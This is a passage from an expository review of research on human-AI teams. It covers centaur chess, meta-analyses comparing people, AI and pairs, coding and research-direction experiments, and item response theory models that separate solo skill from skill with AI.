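The freestyle finalists led the engines of their time by 121 points, or an expected score of about 67%. Leaving out the late moves cuts the lead to 56 points, or about 58%. So the finalists probably had some advantage in 2007 and 2008, though better hardware could account for part of it, and the sample contains only entries that reached a final. By 2013 the best engines playing alone had about caught up with those finalists.

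### A simulated centaur

Krakowski, Luger and Raisch compared the same players' results in ordinary tournaments and in freestyle tournaments, where players can use engines, and found no correspondence between the two. They concluded that playing with an engine requires different skills, perhaps technical ones such as configuring the engine. But the same finding could arise if the engines carried their teams, since the human's chess skill would then hardly matter.

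In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025) separated the two jobs of a centaur, proposing a move and deciding whose move to play. They replaced the human with Maia, a neural network that imitates human moves, here those of a strong amateur rated 1900. Its partner was Leela, a network that learned entirely by playing against itself. Neither network searched through possible continuations.

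At every turn, both networks proposed a move. If they agreed, the team played it. If not, a third program, the *manager*, chose between the two proposals, or picked one at random if it had no preference. The opponent was a version of Stockfish. Each team played 1,000 games, one as White and one as Black from each of 500 opening positions.

In the first experiment, Leela was slightly weaker than Maia. The researchers compared four ways of choosing between them:

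- a coin toss
- an *expert*, a stronger version of Stockfish that scored both moves and took the better one
- a *trained manager*, a network that saw the position but not the proposed moves
- an *oracle*, which tried out both moves against a copy of the actual opponent, played each game to the end with the better of the two networks, and kept the move with the better result

The trained manager learned from positions where Maia and Leela chose different moves. The researchers played each position out twice, once from each move, and trained the manager on the results. They then repeated the process with the improved manager choosing the later moves.

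| Player or manager | Score | Share of potential gain |
|---|---|---|
| Leela alone | 35.2% | – |
| Maia alone | 40.0% | 0% |
| Expert, shallowest search | 47.8% | 20% |
| Expert, best result | 50.1% | 25% |
| Trained manager | 54.4% | 36% |
| Oracle | 79.9% | 100% |

Choosing between Maia's and Leela's moves by coin toss gave a score between theirs, so mixing their moves was not enough to beat both. The oracle doubled Maia's score. The expert achieved at most a quarter of that gain, although at its deepest search it would have scored 94% against the same opponent if it had chosen its own moves.

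Shoresh and Loewenstein attribute the expert's weakness to a "curse of knowledge". The expert rates each move as if it will play the rest of the game itself. It may choose a sacrifice that wins only if ten precise moves follow, which Maia and Leela then fail to find. The trained manager did better because it learned what these two players could do with a position. It also learned some chess, such as giving more weight to pieces under attack, although nobody had shown it how pieces move. The researchers found no sign that it was predicting the two proposed moves.

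The potential gain probably overstates what real centaurs could achieve, because this oracle knows how the opponent will reply, which ordinary oracle selection doesn't require. Any two players who often disagree would give it many chances to find a line that this particular opponent handles badly. The experiment did not include a pair of engines with similar strength, which would have shown how much of the gain came from Maia's human-like play.

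### Why a much weaker player can help, and why it is difficult

The researchers then kept Maia fixed and paired it with three successively stronger versions of Leela, against correspondingly stronger opponents. Both the expert and the trained manager still outperformed Leela alone at the first level, but neither did at the next two. The oracle still produced a considerable gain while rarely choosing Maia's move.

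A player who is weaker on average can still improve a team's results if someone can pick out the cases where that player's move is better. Suppose two players disagree 100 times. In 5 cases, choosing the weaker player's move adds 0.1 points to the expected score. In each of the other 95, it subtracts 0.02 points. Always following the weaker player loses 1.4 points overall, but following that player only in the right 5 cases gains 0.5.

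Now suppose the person choosing is right 80% of the time about both good and bad moves. They catch 4 of the 5 good moves, which gains 0.4 points, but also follow 19 of the bad ones, which loses 0.38, for a net gain of only 0.02. If the weaker player suggests only 2 good moves instead of 5, the same person loses about 0.23 points. As the engine improves, useful human suggestions become rarer, so the person has to get better at recognising them just to avoid losing points.

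This suggests only what could be possible for real players. Maia cannot discuss a plan, question an engine or ask it to analyse a line further, all of which Cramton and Stephen did. The trained managers had also learned about only one pair of players and one opponent, whereas a centaur in a tournament faces different opponents.

### Stronger engines and correspondence chess

There is less evidence from freestyle tournaments after 2008, but it suggests that the advantage of human-engine teams over engines alone was shrinking. In a preliminary analysis of a 2014 freestyle tournament, Regan and colleagues found that people still made the games more forcing than engines did, but that their teams' moves were possibly no better than those of engines playing alone. In the 2017 Ultimate Challenge freestyle tournament, an engine came first and the best human-engine team came third.

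Correspondence chess gives people much more time to contribute. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) permits engines, and games can last for years. In one ICCF team event, *MT-Rittner/Fin Board 4*, players start with 50 days of thinking time and receive 5 more for each of the first 50 moves. They can also claim a result from a *tablebase*, a database of the exact outcome of every position with seven or fewer pieces.

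In the final of the 27th correspondence chess world championship, played from 2011 to 2014, at least 15 of the 136 games had a winner. *27th Correspondence World Championship Tournament* lists the champion, Aleksandr Dronov, with three wins and 13 draws.

The 33rd final, which ran from November 2022 to August 2025, also had 136 games. Tani (2025), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, counts 126 draws and 10 wins. All 10 wins were awarded because Dronov, who was playing again, died during the event. The ten recipients drew all their other games and shared the title.

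Observers had predicted something like this in a November 2023 forum thread, when 55 games had ended in draws. One user said the only win might come from someone miscopying an engine's move, and Williamson (2023), in *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, replied that a player might also withdraw.

Shuffling the pieces at the start, as in Chess960, removes most opening preparation but does not guarantee clear winners. In the federation's 70th-anniversary Chess960 final, which ended in June 2026, the seven players needed an extra tie-break beyond the usual three, which favoured the lower-rated player, according to KSzGK's *70th ICCF Jubilee Chess 960 World Cup (server) final*.

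### Do people still add anything?

People may contribute before the game by choosing the engines and hardware and deciding which openings to prepare. In the 2007 final, Rajlich's team relied on the French Defence, the speciality of his wife and teammate Iweta Rajlich, and scored one win and four draws with it as Black. During a long game, a person can also have an engine spend a night analysing a plan it ranked fifth. Shoresh and Loewenstein also mention collections of unusual positions that people can reason through but very strong engines still get wrong.

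Much of this evidence is old, though, and not all of the human contributions are permanent. A program can build an opening book or compare several engines. Mission Control lost its game in 2007 because of its limited search horizon, but a modern engine with days to calculate can see much further ahead. The engines' blind spots matter only if an opponent, who is also using an engine, allows such a position to arise. If players can draw every game by checking their moves with Stockfish, someone who just copied Stockfish's moves might well do the same.

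Draws can't show how much the human contributed. If both sides play well enough to avoid losing, the score is 50% whether the human found half the moves or none. Suppose a skilled centaur could turn one draw in fifty into a win. With 16 games in a final, that player would gain about one extra win every three championships. That win could easily decide a title that ten people shared with one win each, but the results of any one final would hardly reveal the player's skill.

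Another difficulty is that the opponents are also centaurs. If every player's analysis improves the engine's play by the same amount, the improvements cancel out, as better alliances do in *Diplomacy*. The championship has no official engine-only entry, so the AI-alone score, and therefore T − A, is unknown.

Organisers could measure what the human players add by entering engines that play automatically, with the same hardware and time as the centaurs (humans playing with engines). They would also have to start the games from positions where one side has an advantage, so that fewer end in draws, and have each entry play both sides. If the centaurs scored more than the automatic engines over a few hundred such games, the humans would be adding something.

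## Laboratory studies that test the human, the AI and the pair

Laboratory researchers can give the same tasks to people alone, to the AI alone and to people working with the AI. This **three-arm design** is the most direct test of who produced a team's result, because it measures H, A and T under the same conditions. Researchers can then calculate augmentation, synergy and the effect of removing the human without guessing any of the scores. Correspondence chess doesn't allow this comparison. No engine plays alone in the same event, so nobody knows how much the players add to their engines.

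The two human arms may contain different people, assigned at random, or the same people may do some tasks alone and others with the AI. The AI arm usually takes little work, since researchers only have to run the model on the same tasks and score its answers. The design shows whether the pair needed both members, but not how they worked together.

### The pooled results of 106 experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis included only experiments that reported scores for the human alone, the AI alone and the pair. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified, all published between January 2020 and June 2023. These papers contained 106 experiments, which yielded 370 comparisons because many tested several versions of the AI or used several measures.

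The studies measured different things, such as accuracy, errors and quality, so the researchers converted each result to Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by how much individual scores typically vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Comparisons | Pair against human | Pair against AI | Pair against the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
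| All 370 | 0.64 | 0.30 | −0.23 |
| AI stronger alone (249) | 0.74 | −0.53 | −0.54 |
| Human stronger alone (121) | 0.40 | 2.20 | 0.46 |

Human-AI pairs clearly did better than people working alone (95% interval 0.53 to 0.74) and clearly did worse than whichever member, the human or the AI, did better alone (−0.39 to −0.07). Pairs may have done better than the AI alone on average, but that interval includes zero (−0.03 to 0.62).

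Pairs can score higher on average than both the human and the AI, yet lower on average than the better of the two in each experiment, because the better member is not always the same one. Suppose the human, AI and pair score 60, 80 and 76 in one experiment and 80, 60 and 82 in another. The pair averages 79 and each member averages 70, but the pair scores 4 points below the better member in the first experiment and 2 points above in the second, which averages to 1 point below.

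The overall figure of −0.23 therefore depends heavily on which tasks researchers chose. Vaccaro and colleagues found synergy of −0.53 where the AI was stronger and 0.39 where the human was stronger. The AI was stronger in 67% of the comparisons, and weighting the two results by their shares gives −0.23. If the AI had been stronger in only 42%, the same calculation would give an average of about zero, without any pair working better or worse. As AI improves and becomes the stronger member on more tasks, average synergy could fall even if people use it as well as they do now.

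Where the human is stronger, the better member is the human, so the two comparisons in the table should match, but they are 0.40 and 0.46. Those figures come from a model that estimates both groups together. The separate analysis gives 0.39 for both comparisons, which is probably the better estimate.

### What the two groups suggest about judgement

Where the AI was stronger than the human, the pairs scored on average 0.74 above people alone and 0.54 below the AI alone, so they closed about 58% of the gap. Someone who copied the AI's answer on a random 58% of the items would get the same result. Substitution alone could therefore explain the gain in this group, although some people may have used the AI more skilfully than that.

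Random copying cannot explain the result in the other group, where pairs scored 0.39 higher than people alone even though the AI was weaker than the people. Many participants must have used the AI selectively, or used it for something other than its answer. As with the birds, though, differences in how much people copied could explain part of the gain.

Results also vary widely around the average. Among the 315 comparisons that measured accuracy on decisions, pairs beat the better member in 140, or 44%. Real differences, rather than chance, account for 97.7% of the variation in synergy, with 73.8% between experiments and 23.9% between comparisons within the same experiment. The average is therefore a poor prediction for any particular pair.

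The type of task seemed to matter too. In decision tasks, where people chose between options or gave a number, synergy was −0.27. In creation tasks, such as writing text, it was 0.19. That estimate comes from only 34 comparisons, and its interval runs from −0.09 to 0.48, so the true value could be zero. The difference between the two types was statistically significant (p = 0.006).

Part of that difference may come from how weak the AI was at creation tasks, rather than from creativity itself. In those tasks, the pairs outperformed the AI alone by 1.07 and people alone by only 0.52, which suggests that people were usually better than the AI. In decision tasks, the pairs outperformed the AI by 0.22 and people by 0.65, which suggests the reverse. Many AI systems from those years wrote badly, and synergy is more likely on any type of task where the AI is weak.

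### Do the experiments understate what pairs can do?

In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave its input and the person made the final decision, so the result depended on the person's ability to tell good advice from bad. Explaining the AI's answer made little difference, as synergy was −0.25 with explanations and −0.21 without.

Only three of the experiments divided the work in advance, and their average synergy, 0.22 (−0.42 to 0.87), is too uncertain to interpret. The most successful was probably a 2023 image-classification experiment by Hemmer and colleagues. Their model learned to classify images and to predict how people would classify them. It classified an image itself when its confidence was higher than the confidence it predicted for the person, and sent the rest to the person. People alone classified 67% correctly, the AI alone 75% and the combination 84%. The model decided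 who would answer, so the person did not have to judge the AI's advice.

Comparing the pair with the better of two scores also biases the result slightly against the pair. Each score contains some luck, and the higher one tends to be the luckier one. If the human and the AI are equally good and researchers estimate each score from 50 independent measurements, the higher estimate will be too high by about 0.08 standard deviations on average. This bias could explain part of the overall −0.23, but not the −0.54 where the AI was stronger, because it nearly disappears when one member is much better than the other.

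The same luck probably makes the positive result too small. Some experiments counted as "human stronger" because the people who worked alone happened to do well, which reduces the pair's measured gain over them.

The size of Hedges' g is harder to interpret than its sign, because the size depends on how many items each person answers. Suppose an AI raises everyone's accuracy from 70% to 75%. With 20 items per person, chance alone gives individual scores a standard deviation of about 10 points, so g is about 0.5. With 100 items, the standard deviation is less than half as large and g is about 1.1, though the AI helped just as much. Vaccaro and colleagues note that some of their studies used 500 images and others 15.

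The augmentation result may be too high, because small experiments tended to report larger gains over people working alone. This pattern often appears when researchers publish successes and leave failures unpublished. The synergy results did not show it.

### Old AI, and a trend that did not last

Most of the AI in these experiments is now very old. In 107 of the 370 comparisons, the AI was a simple statistical model, and in another 65 the researchers made up the AI's answers, as Cabrera and colleagues did for the reviews and birds.

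Simple models and deep learning, the kind of neural network behind current AI, helped people by about the same amount, 0.58 and 0.60. The newer technology seemed to make the better partner because its synergy was −0.02, compared with −0.59 for the simple models, but that difference came from how well the AI did without people. Pairs did worse than the simple models alone by 0.32 and better than deep learning alone by 0.61, so the simple models had apparently been tested on tasks where they were far better than people.

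The results by year follow a similar pattern. Synergy rose from −0.56 in papers from 2020 to 0.11 in those from 2023, but the pairs' lead over the AI rose much more than their lead over people. The later experiments mostly seem to have used tasks on which the AI had less of an advantage, so the rise in synergy may not reflect better teamwork.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) extended the work to generative AI, such as chatbots and image generators. AI agents regularly search for new papers, read them and extract the scores. By October 2026 they had collected 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, nearly all of them absent from the earlier analysis.

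The results were similar. Pairs beat people working alone by 0.53 but did worse than the better member working alone by 0.35 (95% interval −0.52 to −0.18). Excluding eight experiments with unusual results reduced that gap to 0.20. The improvement between 2020 and 2023 therefore did not continue, but this does not show that teamwork got worse, because the interval overlaps the earlier one and the tasks are different.

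Only 54 of the 451 experiments tested the AI alone. The other 88% can show that people did better with generative AI, but not whether people and AI together did better than the AI would have done alone. The 54 may also be unrepresentative, for instance if researchers are more likely to test the AI alone when they expect it to do well.

Experiments that divided the work between the human and the AI had higher synergy than those that did not (p = 0.031). This is weak evidence that having a person check complete answers is often a poor use of that person. The researchers tested many such features without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divide the work may also differ in other ways.

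Using AI agents to read the papers could introduce errors, but an AI from another company rechecked the data from 30 papers and found no incorrect scores. The delay before publication is a greater limitation. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, so many of the models in it are probably well behind those people use now.

### Rare mistakes, and the meaning of augmentation

In Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* for the 2024 paper, one reviewer disagreed with the whole approach because people stay involved to catch rare but serious errors, as in the example of the missed tumours. The reviewer wrote that even a 0.1% error rate can cripple a software system. The reviewer also expected that pairs would rarely beat the AI on average as technology improved, but did not think this would end human-AI collaboration.

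In reply, Vaccaro and colleagues recommended scores that give more weight to serious errors. They could not apply such scores to the existing experiments because most had measured plain accuracy. The objection therefore still applies to any claim that people should leave a task because synergy is negative.

A typical laboratory experiment is too small to show whether people catch an AI's rare serious mistakes. If 50 people each check 30 answers from an AI that makes a serious mistake once in a thousand answers, the experiment will contain about one or two serious mistakes. Researchers would have to plant extra mistakes, but people who see a mistake every few minutes may be more alert than people who see one a month.

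Another reviewer changed the field's vocabulary by suggesting the term "augmentation." In revising their paper, Vaccaro and colleagues had introduced "weak synergy" for a pair that beats only one of its members, and they tested for it by comparing pairs with people alone. The reviewer objected that synergy should benefit both members, whereas here a strong AI may just be raising a weaker person's score: "Technically this is true of using Google too." Saying that AI augments people in this sense means that it is a useful tool, like a search engine or a word processor.

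### Coding tasks chosen because the AI fails at them

*CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) used the three-arm design for programming. Its 45 participants were students and recent graduates who regularly used coding agents. Each did two tasks alone and two with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Copilot also attempted 450 versions of the tasks without a person. A solution counted only if it passed every test within an hour.

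| Difficulty | Human alone | AI alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 36.7% | 1.3% | 43.3% |
| Medium | 13.3% | 0.7% | 26.7% |
| Hard | 6.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% |
| All | 18.9% | 0.7% | 31.1% |

The pairs solved 12 more tasks per hundred than people alone (p = 0.007), and 30 more than the AI alone. This is synergy, but the researchers' choice of tasks had largely fixed the AI's score in advance. They built the tasks around things that models handle poorly, such as vague requirements and diagrams, and kept a task only if a widely used model solved at most 5% of its versions and other leading models at most 10%. If they had kept only tasks that the AI nearly always solved, people could have added almost nothing. The experiment therefore cannot show how often programmers and AI achieve synergy in ordinary work.

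The study is much better evidence about how the pairs improved. Copying Copilot's finished solutions would have lowered people's scores, because nearly all of those solutions failed. Even oracle selection, which always picks a correct solution if either member produced one, could have reached at most 19.6%, the sum of the two solo scores. Giving Copilot ten attempts at each task raises its score to 3.1% and that ceiling to 22%, still well below the pairs' 31.1%. Most of the gain must have come from programs that neither member would have finished alone, which Hemmer and colleagues call collaborative potential.

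The scores for unfinished programs suggest how this worked. On average, Copilot's solutions passed 19% of the tests, people's passed 34% and the pairs' passed 50%. Copilot could evidently write useful parts of a program that it could not complete. People had an hour for each task, so Copilot may have helped mainly by writing those parts quickly, which left people more time for the parts it got wrong. About half the participants also said they had adopted a fundamentally different approach that the AI proposed.

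An AI can therefore be a useful partner even if it is nearly useless alone. Riedl and Weidmann's dataset also suggests this, since people in it improved even with a model that scored below the typical person.

The samples are small, with 90 human attempts in each condition. On the hard tasks, the entire difference is two successes versus seven. The models date from July 2025, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that better agents may solve some of these tasks alone. The synergy on those tasks could then disappear, even if people worked with the agents exactly as before.

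*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) proposes a trial in which tasks would not be chosen by whether the AI fails at them. Programmers would work on real problems from open-source projects under four conditions: human alone, AI alone, both working at the same time, and both working at different times. Comparing the last two would show whether being able to intervene while the AI works makes a difference. The paper also suggests testing people without the AI before and after they work with it, to see whether the collaboration improved their own skills.

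### Replacing the expert who directs the AI

Programmers increasingly leave the coding to an agent and decide what it should do. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how much those decisions contribute, using eight AI research tasks in areas such as choosing training data for a language model. In every run, a *researcher* decided which experiments to do and a *coder* carried them out. The coder was always Claude Opus 4.8, and nobody told it whether the researcher was a person or a model.

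The human researchers were 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field before they started. They then described experiments in words, read the coder's reports and chose what to try next. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. Models in the same role had the same coder and the same limit of 40 hours on one graphics processor.

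Claude Opus 5.5, the best model, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). At that efficiency, the model needs about 17 hours of computing to reach a result that took the expert 40. At least two experts attempted each task, and the comparison used only the best of their attempts, so the model's lead over a typical expert was probably larger. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a run with an expert.

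This is a swap, like replacing an AI player with a person in *Honor of Kings*. An expert with the coder is a human-AI pair, and a model with the coder is AI alone. T − A is negative by this measure, because replacing the expert with Opus 5.5 improved the result. Someone who saw only the experts' results might have credited them with directing the coder well, without knowing that Opus 5.5 could direct it better.

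The result does not extend to experts who can use AI freely. No expert could ask Opus 5.5 for ideas or check its plans, and the main experiment had no condition in which a person and a model chose experiments together. TasteVal shows that replacing the expert with the best model improved the choices, but it does not show whether an expert would improve the model's choices.

There is some reason to think an expert could. In the runs that Jaffe and Sherburn read, the strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment, so it was more likely to mistake chance variation for an improvement. But a model could learn to repeat its experiments, or a person could tell it to in one sentence.

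Splitting the work between a researcher and a coder may have affected people more than models. Opus 4.8 did about equally well when it directed a separate coder (0.84 times the experts' efficiency) and when it did both jobs itself (0.80). The study did not make this comparison for the experts, and some of them may be used to getting ideas from their own code.

The tasks also had clear scores and quick feedback. On four of them, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, and its efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The experts had worked with the scores visible, so this does not show that people would have beaten the model under the harder conditions. With only four tasks, the drop could also be due to chance.

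### Teams with simulated people

Hiring experts for long tasks is expensive, so some researchers use language models to play the human. In *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration*, Kotalwar, Das and Rosé (2026) ran 1,482 sessions in which an AI agent analysed archaeological data, either alone or with one or two simulated colleagues. One colleague was told to focus on the data, and the other on what the question meant.

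The agent scored 0.71 out of 1 when it worked alone, 0.68 or 0.69 with one of two colleagues, and 0.63 with both. Useful suggestions often had no effect. In one session, the team had to find the century in which copper first peaked. The colleague asked for broader evidence, but the agent kept using its own method and answered the 9th century BC instead of the 35th.

The researchers then had each team agree at the start on who knew what and who had to approve important steps. This raised the three-member team's score from 0.63 to 0.76. The number of actions hardly changed, but messages tripled from 6 to 18. Since the members and tasks were the same, the gain should come from better coordination. The team's 0.05 lead over the agent working alone is much less certain, because it is no larger than the standard error of either score.

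Simulation makes it easy to compare ways of organising a team, but the "people" here were the same model as the agent, DeepSeek V3.2, with different instructions. They probably shared many of its blind spots and lacked years of experience in archaeology. They also could not get bored, trust the AI too much or resent its interruptions, all of which can determine whether a real person helps. *Collaborative Gym* (2024), which introduced the software for these sessions, warns that simulated people cannot fully replace real ones. The fall from 0.71 to 0.63 shows that adding copies of a model can make a team perform worse, but a real archaeologist might have recognised the right century immediately or approved the wrong one without checking.

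## Statistical models that separate solo skill from skill with AI

Average scores can't show whether someone who does well with an AI is good at working with it or just good at the task. In their November 2026 study, Riedl and Weidmann try to separate the two by estimating each person's ability to work alone and their ability to work with AI. They then test whether the second ability is more than a habit of copying the AI's answers.

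### How the model works

Item response theory is a family of statistical models that estimate people's ability and questions' difficulty together. This matters when people answer different questions, because someone who gets two hard questions right may be more able than someone who gets three easy ones right. In the simplest version, the chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between ability and difficulty:

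P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A person whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The chance rises to 73% if their ability is one log-odds unit higher, and to 88% if it is two units higher.

Riedl and Weidmann use this equation twice for person i and question j:

| Condition | Ability | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | θᵢ | βⱼ |
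| With AI | κᵢ | βⱼ + γⱼ |

Here θ is solo ability, κ is ability with AI, and γ is how much a question's difficulty changes when people have the AI. The difference κ − θ is the person's *boost*. Without γ, people who happened to get questions that suit the AI would look like better collaborators than they are.

The data come from *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), which turned 396 multiple-choice questions on maths, physics and moral reasoning from the AI test MMLU into conversations. People recruited online answered three questions alone and then nine with a chatbot, earning ten cents for each correct answer on top of a $5 fee. The researchers randomly assigned each person either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Some people went straight to the chatbot, while others first recorded their own answer to each question. Nobody could paste questions into the chat,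 so people had to retype or rephrase them.

Riedl and Weidmann analysed 11,008 answers from 667 of these people. Three solo answers are too few to estimate one person's ability precisely, so the model pulls each estimate towards the group average. Even then, the typical uncertainty about one person's solo ability (0.91) is larger than the spread between people (a standard deviation of 0.85). They therefore make claims about the whole group and avoid ranking individuals.

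### The gains, and the first tests for copying

People working alone answered 55.5% of the questions correctly. GPT-4o alone scored 71% and Llama 39%. After adjusting for ability and difficulty, Riedl and Weidmann estimate that GPT-4o raised people's scores by 24 percentage points and Llama by 16, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. They had reported larger gains, 29 and 23 points, in a 2025 version of the study.

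They call these gains synergy, but the gains are measured against the human alone, so they are augmentation. People could get much of the gain from GPT-4o by copying its answers, since it outscored the average person. Llama is the more interesting case because it scored 39%, so a person who copied its answers at random would do worse than before.

No participant had a clearly negative boost with either AI, but each person gave so few answers that the model could easily have missed someone whose performance the AI had harmed.

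To test for copying, Riedl and Weidmann first added each question's AI-alone accuracy to the model. If people's results with AI differed only because some got questions the AI could answer, this adjustment should have removed the differences. The standard deviation across people fell from 1.56 to 1.14, so 73% remained.

Riedl and Weidmann then called a question "unsolvable" for an AI if the AI answered it correctly in at most half of its solo attempts. People still did better on these questions with the AI than alone, by 0.80 log-odds (95% interval 0.59 to 1.01), compared with 1.40 on the solvable ones. For someone with a 40% chance alone, a gain of 0.80 would raise that chance to about 60%, and 1.40 to about 73%. People who gained more on solvable questions also tended to gain more on unsolvable ones (correlation 0.80). Riedl and Weidmann conclude that a single skill, which includes drawing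 out good answers and checking for errors, helps on both.

### Many "unsolvable" questions were solvable

The solo scores of 71% and 39% match the results that Chang and colleagues got when they made the AI reply with a single letter, after showing it five worked examples. In the conversations with people, the same AI could write out its reasoning. Chang and colleagues also tested each AI by giving it the full question and answer options without restricting its reply. The averages below combine their results by subject, with each question counted equally:

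| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 58% | 61% |
| AI alone, one letter | 71% | 39% |
| AI alone, free reply | 87% | 64% |
| People with AI | 78% | 69–73% |

The choice of baseline reverses the result for GPT-4o. The pairs scored 7 points higher than GPT-4o did when it answered with a single letter, but 9 points lower than it did when it could reply freely. A person who could paste the question into the chat and copy the answer would probably have done better than the typical participant.

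The pairs with Llama still beat both solo scores by 5 to 9 points. But people were much better than Llama on the moral questions (79% against 49%) and no better on the others. A fixed rule that gave the moral questions to people and the rest to Llama would score 70%, about the same as the pairs. Most of the apparent synergy could therefore come from knowing which member is better at which subject.

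The free-reply scores also weaken the test on "unsolvable" questions, because Riedl and Weidmann used the one-letter scores to decide which questions were unsolvable. On high-school maths, GPT-4o scored 49% when it replied with one letter and 85% when it replied freely. Llama's score on elementary maths rose from 43% to 88%. The chatbot must therefore have been able to answer many of the "unsolvable" questions in an ordinary conversation, where people could copy its answer. This makes the correlation of 0.80 less surprising, since people who readily copy a correct answer would gain on both sets of questions.

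The same problem affects Riedl and Weidmann's evidence from disagreements, where people kept their own correct answers and adopted the AI's correct answers more often than they would have by copying at random. Suppose someone always copies the chatbot, and it gives them the right answer to a question it got wrong in the one-letter test. If the person's first answer was also right, they seem to have rejected bad advice, even though they only copied the chatbot. Riedl and Weidmann's more conservative estimate allows for some error in sorting the questions and still finds more good choices than random copying would produce, but it still relies on one-letter replies to sort them.

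### Questions that both would probably get wrong

Another of Riedl and Weidmann's tests avoids this problem because it uses the free-reply scores. They fitted one model to the answers from people alone, the AI alone and the pairs, and used it to predict each one's chance of success for every person and question. In cases where the person and the AI each had less than a 50% chance alone, the pairs did 4.6 percentage points better than they would have by always deferring to whichever member was more likely to be right (95% interval 0.9 to 8.1).

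This is their best evidence against plain substitution, but it does not require the pair to find an answer that neither member had. If each member has a 40% chance of being right and their errors are independent, at least one of them is right 64% of the time, which is the ceiling for a pair that only chooses between its members' answers. A pair that scored 45% would beat deference just by choosing fairly well. Riedl and Weidmann report results above such a ceiling only for people whose skill with AI was one standard deviation above average, who beat it by 7.0 points (interval 0.2 to 13.5).

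Different wording could also explain part of the 4.6 points. Suppose an AI has an even chance of solving each of 100 questions under any wording, independently of how it does with other wordings. It will fail about 50 with the test's wording. If researchers then retest only those 50 with a second wording, it will solve about 25, even if the new wording is clumsy. In practice, an AI's results under different wordings are more closely related than this, but selecting questions that it failed in one form will still tend to make a new form look helpful.

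This seems to have happened fairly often in the conversations Chang and colleagues studied. They looked at questions that the pair answered correctly but that the AI, replying freely, got right in fewer than 10% of 50 attempts. GPT-4o gave the right answer in 49% of these conversations, and Llama in 43%. In the rest, people chose correctly without the chatbot giving them the answer. Some may have worked it out from a partly useful reply, but others may have already known it or guessed from the four options.

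### How separate are the two abilities?

In the main analysis, solo ability and ability with AI had a correlation of 0.34 (95% interval 0.15 to 0.54), which would mean that solo ability explains only about 12% of the variation in how well people do with AI. Among people with six solo answers instead of three, the correlation was 0.64 (0.48 to 0.79), which would raise that share to about 41%. Even at the top of that interval, 38% of the variation would remain unexplained, so Riedl and Weidmann conclude that the two abilities are distinct. A model with two abilities also predicted unseen answers better than a model with one.

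The higher correlation may reflect more precise measurement, but these people also worked differently. They recorded their own answer to each question before asking the chatbot, and many may have kept that answer. That alone would raise the correlation between their solo skill and their results with AI.

A model's estimate of a person's ability with AI may also reflect how often they copy the AI rather than how well they collaborate with it. Suppose two people each score 50% alone and use a chatbot that is right 87% of the time. The one who always copies it will score 87%, and the one who copies it on a random half of the questions will score about 69%. A model fitted only to right and wrong answers would estimate a much higher ability with AI for the first person, though neither has judged any of the chatbot's replies.

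Some of Riedl and Weidmann's other results fit this explanation. A person one standard deviation higher in the part of AI skill unrelated to solo skill gained 0.65 log-odds on an average question. That advantage would shrink to about 0.16 on a question one standard deviation harder for GPT-4o. Such people seem to benefit mainly when the AI is likely to be right, as they would if they readily copied its answers. But skilled collaborators would also get more from an AI that knows more, so this pattern can't distinguish skilled collaboration from copying.

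The variance in ability fell by about 59% when people used AI, from 1.39 to 0.58, and weaker people gained most. The standard deviation, a more intuitive measure of the gap between people, fell by about 35%. Copying the AI's answers would also narrow the gap, and if everyone always copied the same AI, the gap would disappear. Riedl and Weidmann acknowledge that the test's maximum score adds to the narrowing, because people who already get most questions right have little room to improve.

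Riedl and Weidmann also checked whether practice might have raised the later scores, since everyone worked alone first. They added 3,056 answers from people who did a second round alone before using the chatbot. Those people did slightly worse in the second round, probably because they were tired, so the order of the tasks may have made the AI look a little less useful than it was. Different starting assumptions about how much people vary barely changed the estimates, and letting questions differ in how well they separate strong from weak people did not reliably improve the model.

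They also looked for people whose boost was unusually large or small on hard questions, and found no sign of them. In simulations, their method would usually have detected such differences if they were at least 16% as large as the general variation in boost. They suggest that people adapt to the AI but the AI does not adapt to people. The data can't confirm this, because each person answered a given question with the AI only once, so a good match between a person, a question and an AI can't be distinguished from luck.

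Riedl and Weidmann apply item response theory mostly to people, which is what it was designed for. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) warn that data from AI tests often differ from data from human tests. Their concern applies more to the combined model behind the 4.6 points, because that model also includes the AI's solo attempts.

Similar models can track whether solo ability changes. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles without AI before and after a period when they could ask it for help. Those who spent more of that period working alone improved more. Practice may have helped them, or people who were learning quickly may have had less need to ask.

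### Advice without conversation

For comparison, Riedl and Weidmann analysed data from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020). In that experiment, people judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. They saw an AI's answer and its confidence, with an explanation in most conditions, but couldn't reply to the AI. Bansal and colleagues chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as people, because earlier studies had mostly used an AI that was much more accurate than people, which left little room for synergy.

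The human-AI pairs did better than either the person or the AI alone on all three tasks. Adding explanations did not make the pairs more accurate than showing only the AI's answer and confidence. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

Riedl and Weidmann used 65,840 answers from 1,621 people and separated the items by whether the AI was right:

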